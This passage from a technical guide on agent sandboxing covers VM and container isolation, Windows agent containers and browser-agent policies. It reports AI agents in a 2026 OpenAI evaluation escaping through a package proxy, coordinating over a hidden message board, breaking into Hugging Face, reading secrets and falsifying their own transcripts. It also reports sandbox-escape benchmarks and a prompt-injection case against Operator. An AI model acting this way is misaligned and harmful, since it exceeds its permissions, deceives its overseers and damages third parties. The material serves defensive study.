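A credential proxy prevents the agent from copying the secret, but not from using it. If the stored token permits deleting the project, the planted comment can make the agent request the deletion, and the proxy will attach the token. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, so the token should permit no more than the task requires. A server can also return a new credential in its response, and the agent would hold that credential unless the proxy removes it.

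### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the permitted egress

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their sandboxes through a permitted service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research.

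The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, so that agents could install software. Some other research workloads could also use WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central controls.

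Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. The agents found flaws that let them use it to send requests to outside addresses. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then reached it through Artifactory. The sandbox's network rule worked as written, but it allowed traffic to a service with much broader network access than the sandbox had.

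Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to one another, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could leave entries that other agents could read. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents used each system they reached to extend their access. They took over a test application that another organisation ran on the cloud service Modal and used it as a relay. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

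### Alerts and responses

The dates below come from OpenAI and, for the restart and Hugging Face's lockout, also from METR. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help in Artifactory | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team at OpenAI observed message-board use and disallowed internet access |
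| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | Responders investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Caused an outage of Artifactory | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Shared 14 Hugging Face credentials, then ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
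| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI blocked the evaluation | OpenAI connected the two intrusions, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its part |

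Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The record for June better fits a failure to act. Responders to the 27 June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

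The responders on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account and treated the problem as a compromised server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, though an internal team had observed it in May. The responders closed the known routes, and the evaluations resumed. The technical report lists no further alert until 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access.

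Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store and took control of the host machine running one of the Artifactory containers. A person who investigates before deciding may be too slow to stop agents that work this fast.

OpenAI is the only source for this account of who knew what. METR had six days on site and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response.

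Other accounts differ on timing. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilding of Artifactory under 8 July, but the technical report and METR both give 6 July. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), which the development-tools company GitLab wrote two weeks before the detailed reports appeared, puts the escape within the first hour. But the earliest run that METR reviewed began at about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before the first outside connection, and other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory since May.

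The two detailed reports also give different start times for the message board of 8 July. OpenAI records the first entry at 16:01, while METR records the first message at 23:00. METR also found that the agent that started the board learned how to create entries seven hours before it wrote a message, so the 16:01 entry was probably a test.

### The records that survived

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own security data. A language model sorted the alerts, and the correlation between them exposed the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face then reconstructed the agents' actions from their logs on a code sandbox they had used. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

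OpenAI had the contents of the message board, which it copied on 20 July, and transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool requests. METR worked from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because containers had been reset. They also lacked times for individual actions, which METR had to reconstruct. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read material too long for its staff, and warns that it may have missed errors.

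The agents had also falsified some of the transcripts. In about 7 percent of those METR reviewed, an agent had interfered with the part of the system that carried out tool requests, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the steps that set it up remained visible. But a record that depends on components the agent can alter is weaker evidence than one made where the agent has no access. The board has a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that held it by the time OpenAI copied it. METR considers it unlikely that they altered entries but can't rule it out.

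### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own at the end of July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity evaluations dated back to April and had misconfigured isolation. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

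The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs with internet access. These runs show what agents do without network restrictions, but they don't test whether a sandbox can contain them.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the DNS filter and queried an outside chatbot. The cryptographer Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model. The case shows why a sandbox has to control DNS lookups as strictly as connections.

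### Narrowing what a reachable service can do

The events of early July are a reason to limit what the proxy itself can reach instead of relying on repairs. On 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, but a day and a half later the agents got back onto the internet through another flaw.

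GitLab recommends limiting a package proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. With this limit, the new flaw would have let the agents reach only those registries, unless they also broke the limit. A separate firewall has to enforce it, because the agents later ran their own code inside Artifactory and could have changed its settings. OpenAI has since added independent firewall controls and measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. The firewall or proxy should also permit only downloads, since data or malicious code can get out through a registry that accepts uploads, as happened with the package on PyPI.

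Every service that the sandbox can reach needs to be secured like a server on the public internet. For a package service, this means prompt updates, no access to administrative functions and no credentials shared among many agents. OpenAI's agents had shared credentials for Artifactory and used them for the first message board. Withdrawing these was sensible but not sufficient, because after the rebuild the agents could create entries without credentials. On 19 July, they exploited a publicly known flaw in the kernel that Artifactory ran on. Green criticises OpenAI for leaving the flaw unpatched for weeks.

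Monitoring a package proxy is comparatively easy because its normal traffic is uniform. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function. There was plenty for such alerts to detect at OpenAI. The part of Artifactory's cache that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries. METR estimates from an initial inspection that ordinary use produced under 5 percent of the entries that were not messages.

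The operator should also test the sandbox before each run, because a previously correct policy may no longer be in force. OpenAI's network settings varied by workload, and the company warns that several unrelated changes can combine to create a gap. A short program inside the sandbox can try to reach a forbidden address, look up a forbidden hostname, post to a read-only service and call the proxy's administrative functions. The run should start only if every attempt fails. This test would probably have exposed the faulty isolation in Anthropic's evaluations, but not the flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI did not yet know about.

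## Containers and virtual machines

Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents broke into, ran in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, like those bubblewrap uses. A program called a container runtime sets it up from an image, a stored copy of a Linux system's files. The container's processes send system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the host, the machine that runs the container. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex also share the host's kernel, so an exploitable fault in that kernel can defeat a container or either sandbox.

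Two other arrangements put more code between the agent and the host kernel. gVisor, a Google project, handles most system calls in a kernel that runs in user mode. A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel on partly simulated hardware.

### One file, opened four ways

Suppose the agent in the failing-test example runs `cat` on a source file, and `cat` calls `openat`.

When a restricted process tries to open a file, the host kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the path, checks it against the Landlock rules and opens the file. The sandbox is therefore secure only if there are no exploitable faults in the kernel code that the permitted system calls can reach or, with Sandlock, in the supervisor.

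In a container, the host kernel does much the same work but looks up file paths in the container's file tree. The runtime also has to be free of exploitable faults, because it builds that tree with high privileges. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a study of five sandbox products, classifies 13 of the 16 published flaws in runc, the runtime Docker uses, as container escapes.

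gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel opens anything. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main components: the Sentry, which does the work of a kernel, and the Gofer, which handles files. In one mode, gVisor uses seccomp to redirect `openat` to the Sentry. The Sentry requests the file from the Gofer, and the Gofer opens it through the host kernel. An attacker therefore needs a fault in the Sentry, the Gofer or the smaller part of the host kernel that these two use.

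In a VM, `openat` goes to the guest kernel, which serves only that VM. The guest kernel finds the file on a virtual disk and requests the blocks that hold it. A host program called the virtual machine monitor simulates the disk and reads the blocks from a disk image. The host kernel receives a request to read the image, but not the file's path. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel needs another flaw to escape the VM, either in the monitor, in the host kernel's virtualization code (KVM on Linux) or in the processor.

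A microVM is a VM with a small kernel and few simulated devices. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for several of its cloud services, runs microVMs. According to *Tide* (2026), hosted agent platforms such as E2B and Amazon's AgentCore give each agent its own microVM, because one machine serves many customers and a shared kernel separates them too weakly. The harness runs inside the microVM along with the agent's commands, so a fault in the harness does not by itself expose the host.

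### How much of the host kernel remains exposed

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed the five products with default settings on one server and traced each product's main host process while the sandbox repeatedly loaded two Python data libraries. The three microVM products used between 8 and 25 different host system calls, gVisor used 41, and the container product, Daytona, used 62. Firecracker's seccomp filter permits at most 55 calls, and the filter for gVisor's Sentry permits 84. Daytona had less protection than an ordinary Docker container because it starts containers in a mode that turns off Docker's default seccomp filter.

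These counts give an upper limit on how much kernel code an attacker can reach, but they don't show how many flaws that code contains. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws published in the two years to May 2026, compared with four in runc, three in gVisor and two in Firecracker. A container is exposed to every kernel flaw that an unprivileged program can trigger. In a VM, the same flaw normally affects only the guest kernel, and gVisor often doesn't pass the relevant call to the host.

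The low flaw counts for the other components need careful interpretation. All four runc flaws and both Firecracker flaws could help a program escape, while none of gVisor's could. Libkrun, the monitor inside the product Microsandbox, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov think this is most likely because nobody has looked for them. They found no sign that its developers test it with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of automatically generated input to expose faults. gVisor is fuzzed continuously, and the results are public.

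### Start-up, compatibility and privileges

| Arrangement | Start-up time | Compatibility | Privileges required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | Runs the host's own tools, once they have access to their temporary directories | None |
| Bubblewrap | About 30 ms | Runs the host's own tools in a file tree the user assembles | None, if the system permits user namespaces |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | Runs Linux programs on a guest kernel, and needs a disk image | Access to KVM |
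| gVisor | About 200 ms | Runs most Linux programs, but some build tools depend on details of system calls | None in its rootless mode |
| Rootless Docker | About 300 ms | Runs Linux programs from an image | None, after an administrator has configured user namespaces |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who develop one of the systems in the table. They describe measurements only for Sandlock and for Docker with administrator rights, which took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command, and don't explain how they obtained the other figures. In *Tracekit Box*, which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, Ghosh (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, somewhat longer than the time in the table.

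Differences in start-up time matter most if the harness creates a new sandbox for each command. At 30 commands a minute, a 300 ms start-up adds nine seconds of waiting per minute. A VM that stays up for the whole session adds the delay only once.

Some overhead continues after start-up. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new TCP connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40 percent slower. Neither delay mattered there, because each model response took between half a second and three seconds. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files, so the slower reads could well delay it noticeably.

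Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM over Sandlock where hostile code from several customers shares a host.

### SideKernel, a virtual machine for coding agents

macOS users can also run an agent in a local VM. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, presents a sandbox built on Apple's virtualization framework. When the user types `sidekernel` in a project directory, it starts a small Linux VM with that directory inside. The user then runs Claude Code in the VM, so its file tools and tool servers face the same boundary as its shell commands.

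The threat model assumes that the agent is the adversary and controls everything in the VM, whether because of a planted instruction or its own error. SideKernel is meant to protect the Mac's running system and all files outside the shared directory. It is also meant to stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other computers, but its network control is coarse. A switch blocks all outgoing traffic except requests to Anthropic's model service. To fetch the comments from the issue tracker in the failing-test example, the agent needs the switch off, which also lets it send the project's files anywhere.

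Prasakis tested whether five sandboxes had built-in ways to do 23 things, such as open a shared file or keep an installed package after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. The tests didn't measure speed, resistance to attack or how easy a feature is to use. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

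The tests address problems reported in an informal survey. Of 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Most of those 35 had never considered it. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common among developers in general.

SideKernel also can't replace Seatbelt for every project. Its VM runs Linux, which makes it unsuitable for testing native Mac applications.

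### Shared folders, credentials and host services

A VM protects only what stays outside it. SideKernel shares the project directory in both directions, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there. The guest kernel sends file requests for this directory to software on the host, which opens the real files, so that software must also be free of exploitable faults. If the programmer shares her whole home directory, the agent can read her credentials file without attacking the VM. Even a narrow share lets the agent write files that her editor or git may later act on, as in the escapes Cohen and colleagues reported.

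A credential inside the VM works on any server that accepts it and that the VM can reach. If the programmer copies in a cloud key so that a test can log in, a planted comment can make the agent use that key or send it out of the VM. SideKernel keeps the user's Claude login on the host and adds it to requests through a proxy, but it does not do the same for other secrets.

Credentials can also let a model cross the boundary between two sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which each container runs inside a VM. During development, models escaped the container into the VM by logging in with default credentials instead of exploiting the flaw under test. The researchers removed these credentials before the final runs.

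Connections between the VM and the host can create security risks in both directions. A database or printing service that accepts connections from the VM runs with its own permissions on the host, so a fault in it gives the agent a way around the VM. SideKernel also automatically makes each port the agent opens available at the Mac's local address. This is convenient for previewing a website, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use it to offer harmful services to programs on the Mac.

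Ghosh closes many of these openings in Tracekit Box by copying files and checking what comes back. Each job gets a Firecracker VM with no network card, and a program on the host handles every exchange with it:

1. The host program copies the project to a read-only disk, leaving out `.git` and common types of credential file.
2. The agent's changes go to a second, initially empty disk.
3. Connections go through a proxy, which refuses the host's own addresses and those of private networks. It also masks credentials, much as Claude Code does.
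4. When the job ends, software inside the VM turns the changes into a patch. The host program treats the patch as untrusted and checks each file before it writes anything to the project. Sensitive files need the user's explicit consent.

In return, the programmer can't see changes to the project live, because they reach her copy only after the job ends. The host program also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Ghosh fuzzed the code that handles these exchanges and found nine problems, all since fixed. The system passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, which tested intended behaviour and were not an independent attempt to break it. Ghosh makes no guarantees about what the agent sends to an approved server or whether a permitted change is harmless.

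### Fixes that arrive late

A sandbox product usually includes a particular version of someone else's engine, such as Firecracker or runc, so its users are protected from a newly published flaw only when the product adopts the engine's fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared how long engines took to release fixes with how long products took to adopt them, and found that most of the delay was in adoption. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, another VM monitor, released nearly all their fixes on the day they announced the flaw. gVisor's developers released their recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public.

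The products differed far more in May 2026:

| Product | Engine | State of the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Same version for 471 days; fixes for two serious flaws missing for at least 90 and 7 days |
| E2B, on the user's own servers | Firecracker | Same version for 399 days; a fix for a possible escape missing for at least 44 days |
| E2B, in its own cloud | Firecracker | Version not public |
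| Microsandbox | libkrun | New version every one to three months |
| gVisor | gVisor | Current |
| Daytona | runc | Current, if the user follows the standard installation |

The installed versions were 471 and 399 days old, but users lacked a fix for a known flaw for at most about three months in these examples. That is still a long time for a published flaw to stay open to an agent that can read the announcement and write code. The type of sandbox does not determine how up to date it is. Daytona's containers share the host's kernel but had the latest fixes, whereas Arrakis had a separate kernel for each sandbox but an outdated monitor.

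Operating-system packages can further delay security fixes. Ubuntu declined to add three runc fixes to its standard package for version 24.04 because it considered the changes too intrusive. A Daytona user who installed that package instead of Docker's own would have remained exposed.

### Tests of escape

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can break out. In the March results of SandboxEscapeBench (Marchand et al.), models escaped from containers with known misconfigurations but solved no tasks at the two highest difficulty levels. An update reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), an August post from the security company Trail of Bits, concludes from a model's repeated success against one VM that an ordinary VM can no longer be relied on to hold a sufficiently advanced agent.

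The tests differ in several ways:

| | SandboxEscapeBench, March | SandboxEscapeBench, update | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | Claude Mythos Preview and three others | GPT 5.6-Cyber |
| Target | 18 tasks, each with a known weakness added on purpose | The same tasks | A VM on a developer's Linux machine, with the common monitor QEMU |
| Effort | Five attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens each | Five attempts per task, up to 100 million tokens each | Many hours of work with little prompting |

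SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can find and exploit a weakness that is known to be present. It does not measure how often a well-configured, fully patched container fails, and it excludes attacks on the VM around the container. The update changed both the models and the token limit, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the models alone. Still, a result of zero in March did not mean that the next models would also fail with a higher token limit.

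The Trail of Bits test used a realistic target, but only one machine. Dinaburg counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before the agent had read the target file. The first two escapes relied on flaws that were already public or that the software's developers had fixed. For the third, Dinaburg installed the newest version of QEMU, and the agent found previously unknown flaws. The agent ran on the host and worked on the VM from there, so it may have had information that an agent confined to the VM would lack. Some of the host processor's protections were also turned off. QEMU can simulate many more devices than Firecracker, so the test is weak evidence of how long Firecracker would have withstood the agent.

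### Making an escape harder and less useful

Running less code at the boundary gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws. An operator can choose a virtual machine monitor with few devices and turn off shared folders, clipboards and port forwarding when the task does not need them. This has limits, since Dinaburg's third target was already a version of QEMU with only the necessary features.

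Fast patching removes the easiest routes, but it doesn't protect against flaws that only the agent has found. The operator has to check the versions of both the engine and the product, and update the host and guest kernels separately. Watching security announcements is not enough, because some of the fixes missing from Dinaburg's machine had never been labelled as security fixes.

With nested boundaries, an agent that breaks through one can still be contained by another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Marchand and colleagues cite, treats a VM as the minimum and recommends a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The monitor needs limits too. In all five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the engine's process on the host ran as the administrator, so someone who took it over could start with extensive rights. Firecracker includes a tool, the jailer,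 that restricts the monitor, but Tracekit Box does not use it yet.

AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs, kept the agent in Dinaburg's test from completing its attack after it found a vulnerable printing service on the host. But each layer of protection adds code that may have faults, and one of Firecracker's two recent flaws was in the jailer. Layers that depend on the same host kernel can also fail together.

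If the agent's VM runs on a spare computer with no personal files or reusable credentials, an agent that escapes the VM gains access only to that computer. Two of the 26 sandbox users in Prasakis's survey worked this way. The spare computer still needs network restrictions, since an escaped agent could otherwise attack the programmer's main machine over the local network. The programmer also has to inspect the repaired code before running it on her main machine, where it would have her full permissions.

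## Agents that operate desktop and browser applications

A coding agent starts its own commands, so a sandbox around those commands limits what the agent can do. Other agents operate software made for people, such as a mail client, word processor or web browser. The application opens the files and makes the connections, often while already logged in to the user's accounts, and restrictions on the agent's harness do not apply to the application.

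### Screenshots, accessibility interfaces and browser automation

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental Windows agent that clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Such agents work in the same loop as a coding agent, but the model receives screenshots instead of command output and returns actions such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness passes each action to the operating system as simulated mouse or keyboard input, which the operating system delivers to the application.

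An agent can also use accessibility interfaces, which operating systems provide for screen readers. These interfaces give the harness a list of the controls in a window, with their names and types. The model can choose the button named "Archive" without estimating its position, and the harness sends the application a request to activate it. This works only if the application's developers labelled its controls properly.

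Browser agents often control the browser through automation libraries such as Playwright. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the harness first captures a screenshot and the DOM, the browser's internal structure of the elements on a page. The model then picks an action from a fixed set, such as click, scroll or navigate, and specifies an element or a web address.

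With all of these methods, the tool request contains little information about the action's effect. Meng and colleagues point out that a click may read an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. A rule permitting clicks only at certain coordinates would be useless, because the same position holds a different button on another page or at another screen resolution.

### The application's name on the agent's work

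Suppose an agent in the programmer's Windows session uses her word processor to overwrite a report. The harness only simulates keystrokes. In response, the word processor makes the system call that writes the file, so the kernel checks the word processor's permissions, which are the same as the programmer's. A sandbox that denies the harness access to the report does not prevent the change because the harness never opens the file.

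The record also cannot distinguish the agent's edits from the programmer's. In both cases, it shows that the word processor changed the report under her account. If she started the word processor before the agent began, it is not a child of the harness, so a tracer that follows only the harness and its child processes misses the write entirely.

The operating system cannot solve this by refusing simulated input either, because that would block the unwanted edit along with everything else the agent does through the screen.

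### A separate Windows account and desktop

Microsoft's answer is to have the agent use a different account from the user's and open its own copies of the applications. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. An administrator turns on a setting that is off by default. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, which means an account without administrator rights.
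3. The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can use applications there while the user carries on in her own session, and it has only a limited view of her desktop.
4. If the agent requests personal files, Windows asks the user whether to share six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.
5. Applications that the agent operates run under the agent's account, so Windows can distinguish their actions from the user's.

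With this arrangement, when the agent's word processor tries to overwrite the report, the kernel treats the request as coming from a different account than the programmer's. Access control lists, which specify the accounts that may use each file, can therefore block the agent while still allowing the programmer access. By default, the agent cannot read her credentials file if it is in her profile but outside the six folders.

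The default access is still broad, since many people keep most of their documents in these folders. Agents can write to the folders as well as read them. The first preview shared all six with every agent while the setting was on. A later build let users choose whether each agent always has access, must ask every time or never has access, but the choice applies to all six folders together. A user who wants help with one spreadsheet in Documents therefore also gives the agent access to her photographs.

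The agent's account can also open any folder that all signed-in users can, and any application installed for all users. An administrator can limit its access to applications by installing them only for particular accounts. Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document or on the screen can lead an agent to leak data or install malware. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* focuses on this warning.

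For auditing, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an agent ID, distinct from the user's, so that administrators can trace each action to the agent. It also described event logs for agent connectors, which are MCP servers that let an agent call an application's functions directly. A proxy in Windows checks and logs each call. These logs can be more informative than a record of clicks because each call names the function. They don't help when the agent clicks through an application that has no connector.

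An ordinary log is also weaker evidence than a tamper-evident one, in which any later alteration is detectable. Microsoft's principles for agents state that Windows "should be able to verify" their actions with a tamper-evident audit log. This is a goal, and the description of the preview does not include such a log.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

A coding agent that runs short commands does not need a separate desktop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that offers several kinds of isolation under one policy format. The developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC translates this policy, which the agent does not control, into rules for the chosen container.

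Process containers restrict a program inside the user's own session. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, they use AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. AppContainer is a built-in Windows feature that runs a process with a restricted identity. Process containers suit coding agents because they add little delay.

Process containers alone don't solve the word processor problem, because the word processor runs outside the container. The toolkit's preview did include rules for the clipboard, the display and access to graphical interfaces. A developer could use these rules to keep contained code away from the user's windows, but then an agent meant to operate those windows couldn't do its job.

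Session containers are closer to the agent workspace. Each has its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, and Windows attributes activity in the container to that account. In July, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quoted Microsoft's plan to support only non-interactive sessions at first. By the October release, Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* described session containers as a way for agents to use applications without disturbing the main session.

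Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent asked to update a website. The agent may read and write the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. If the model tries to change it as the quickest way to finish, the container blocks the write.

Developers often do not know in advance which files a task needs, so MXC has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy does not permit. Learning mode blocks the same operations and also lists them in a report. Permissive mode allows and records them, which helps developers write a policy, but the policy provides no protection while this mode is on. Clubic notes that the reports exist only for process containers on Windows. Developers of agents that use a desktop in a session container therefore have to find missing permissions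 another way.

During the preview, Microsoft warned that some policies the toolkit generated were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It promised to correct those policies before a wider release. MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, and Codex and GitHub Copilot already support it. General availability means Microsoft considers MXC ready for ordinary use, but it is not independent evidence that the containers withstand attack.

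The state of Microsoft's features in October 2026 is as follows:

| Feature | State |
|---|---|
| MXC process containers, session containers and Linux containers on Windows | Generally available, on recent builds of Windows 11 |
| MXC microVMs | Experimental |
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Experimental |
| Use of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to distinguish agents from users | Announced for later |
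| Central control of local agents and containers through Agent 365 and Intune, Microsoft's management services | Announced for later |
| Tamper-evident audit log of agents' actions | Stated principle |

Attribution is most developed for agents that have a separate local account. A coding agent in a process container normally runs in the user's session, so the account name does not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the agent's processes and their access tokens, which record each process's identity and privileges. A tag on the agent's processes would not by itself mark a word processor that the user had started, even if the agent was operating it.

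### Archiving a message or forwarding it

Suppose the programmer asks an agent to archive a message from a client. The agent operates a mail client that is signed in to her mailbox. It opens the message and forwards it to an outside address, perhaps because text in the message instructed it to, or because it chose the wrong button. The kernel, the mail client and the mail server each have some information about this and some power to prevent it:

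| | Can record | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The process, its Windows account, the server's address, the time and the amount of data | Connections to the mail server |
| Mail client | The forward command, the message and the recipient | Forwarding, if the client has such a setting |
| Mail server | The login, the message and the recipient | Sending by a particular login or to particular recipients |

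Forwarding an email and archiving it are hard to distinguish at the kernel level. Many mail clients use one encrypted connection for everything, and it may have been open since before the agent started. Blocking that connection prevents forwarding, but archiving also fails, at least until the client can reach the server again. Older mail setups are easier to control because they use IMAP to move messages between folders and SMTP, on a different port, to send them. Blocking the SMTP port then prevents forwarding while still allowing archiving.

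The mail client can identify exactly which command it carried out. It could ask for confirmation before sending anything to a new address, but an agent that controls the mouse can usually click the confirmation too. A confirmation protects the programmer only if it appears somewhere the agent cannot click, such as on her phone. The agent can also delete the copy in the Sent folder.

The mail server can enforce a rule more reliably than the client, because the agent cannot change the server's settings or logs through an ordinary mailbox. For instance, the server can hold all mail to outside addresses until somebody approves it. But the server identifies the sender by the mail login. If the agent works in its own Windows account and the mail client there signs in with the programmer's password, the server attributes the agent's mail to the programmer, even though Windows attributes the action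 to the agent.

The programmer could give the agent its own mail login, with permission to read and move messages in her mailbox but not to send any. The server would then block the forward whatever the agent clicked, and would record the agent's actions under that login. This works for archiving but not for tasks that include replying. Once the agent may send mail, the server needs a narrower rule, such as a list of allowed recipients, and that list may omit a legitimate address, such as that of a client's colleague.

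None of the three can compare the forward with what the programmer requested, because her request went only to the harness.

### Reading and buying on one site

If the programmer reads her mail in a browser, the operating system has even less information. The mail site is one of many open pages, and the browser handles their files and connections. Chrome, for instance, divides its work among several processes, but one of them normally makes the network requests for all tabs. A kernel rule for that process applies to both the agent's tab and the page the programmer is reading.

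A list of permitted sites does not limit what an agent can do within a site. An agent that compares prices in an online shop needs access to the same address that accepts orders. Since the browser is already signed in and may have a stored payment method, the agent can buy something without learning a password or card number.

Browsers normally stop code on one site's pages from reading another site's pages. An agent can still carry text between sites without breaking this rule, because it can read the text in one tab and type it into another, as a person can.

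Meng and colleagues analyse an attack of this sort on Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue. An attacker had planted instructions in the issue, telling the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to a site the attacker controlled.

As a defence, the researchers tried to stop another browser agent from navigating to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result. Blocking one action was not enough because several sequences of ordinary clicks led to the same page.

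### Rules for web requests

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. A click has no fixed meaning, but the request it causes often does. On Amazon, for example, a GET request for the cart page displays the cart, while a POST request to a certain checkout address places an order. However the agent reaches the order button, the browser has to send that POST request to buy anything.

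A decrypting proxy could check the same methods and paths, but Meng and colleagues note that controls outside the browser tend to be coarse and may affect unrelated traffic. They implemented ceLLMate as a Chrome extension, which has access to both the request and the page. It works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that maps requests to named actions such as `ViewCart` and `PlaceOrder`.
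2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition.
3. A language model reads the user's task and selects the policies it requires. The user can correct the selection before approving it.
4. The extension checks each request from the agent's browser session against the approved policies.

The model that selects policies receives only the user's task and the policy descriptions. It selects them before the agent opens any web page, so text on a page cannot influence the choice. The permissions then stay fixed unless the user changes them.

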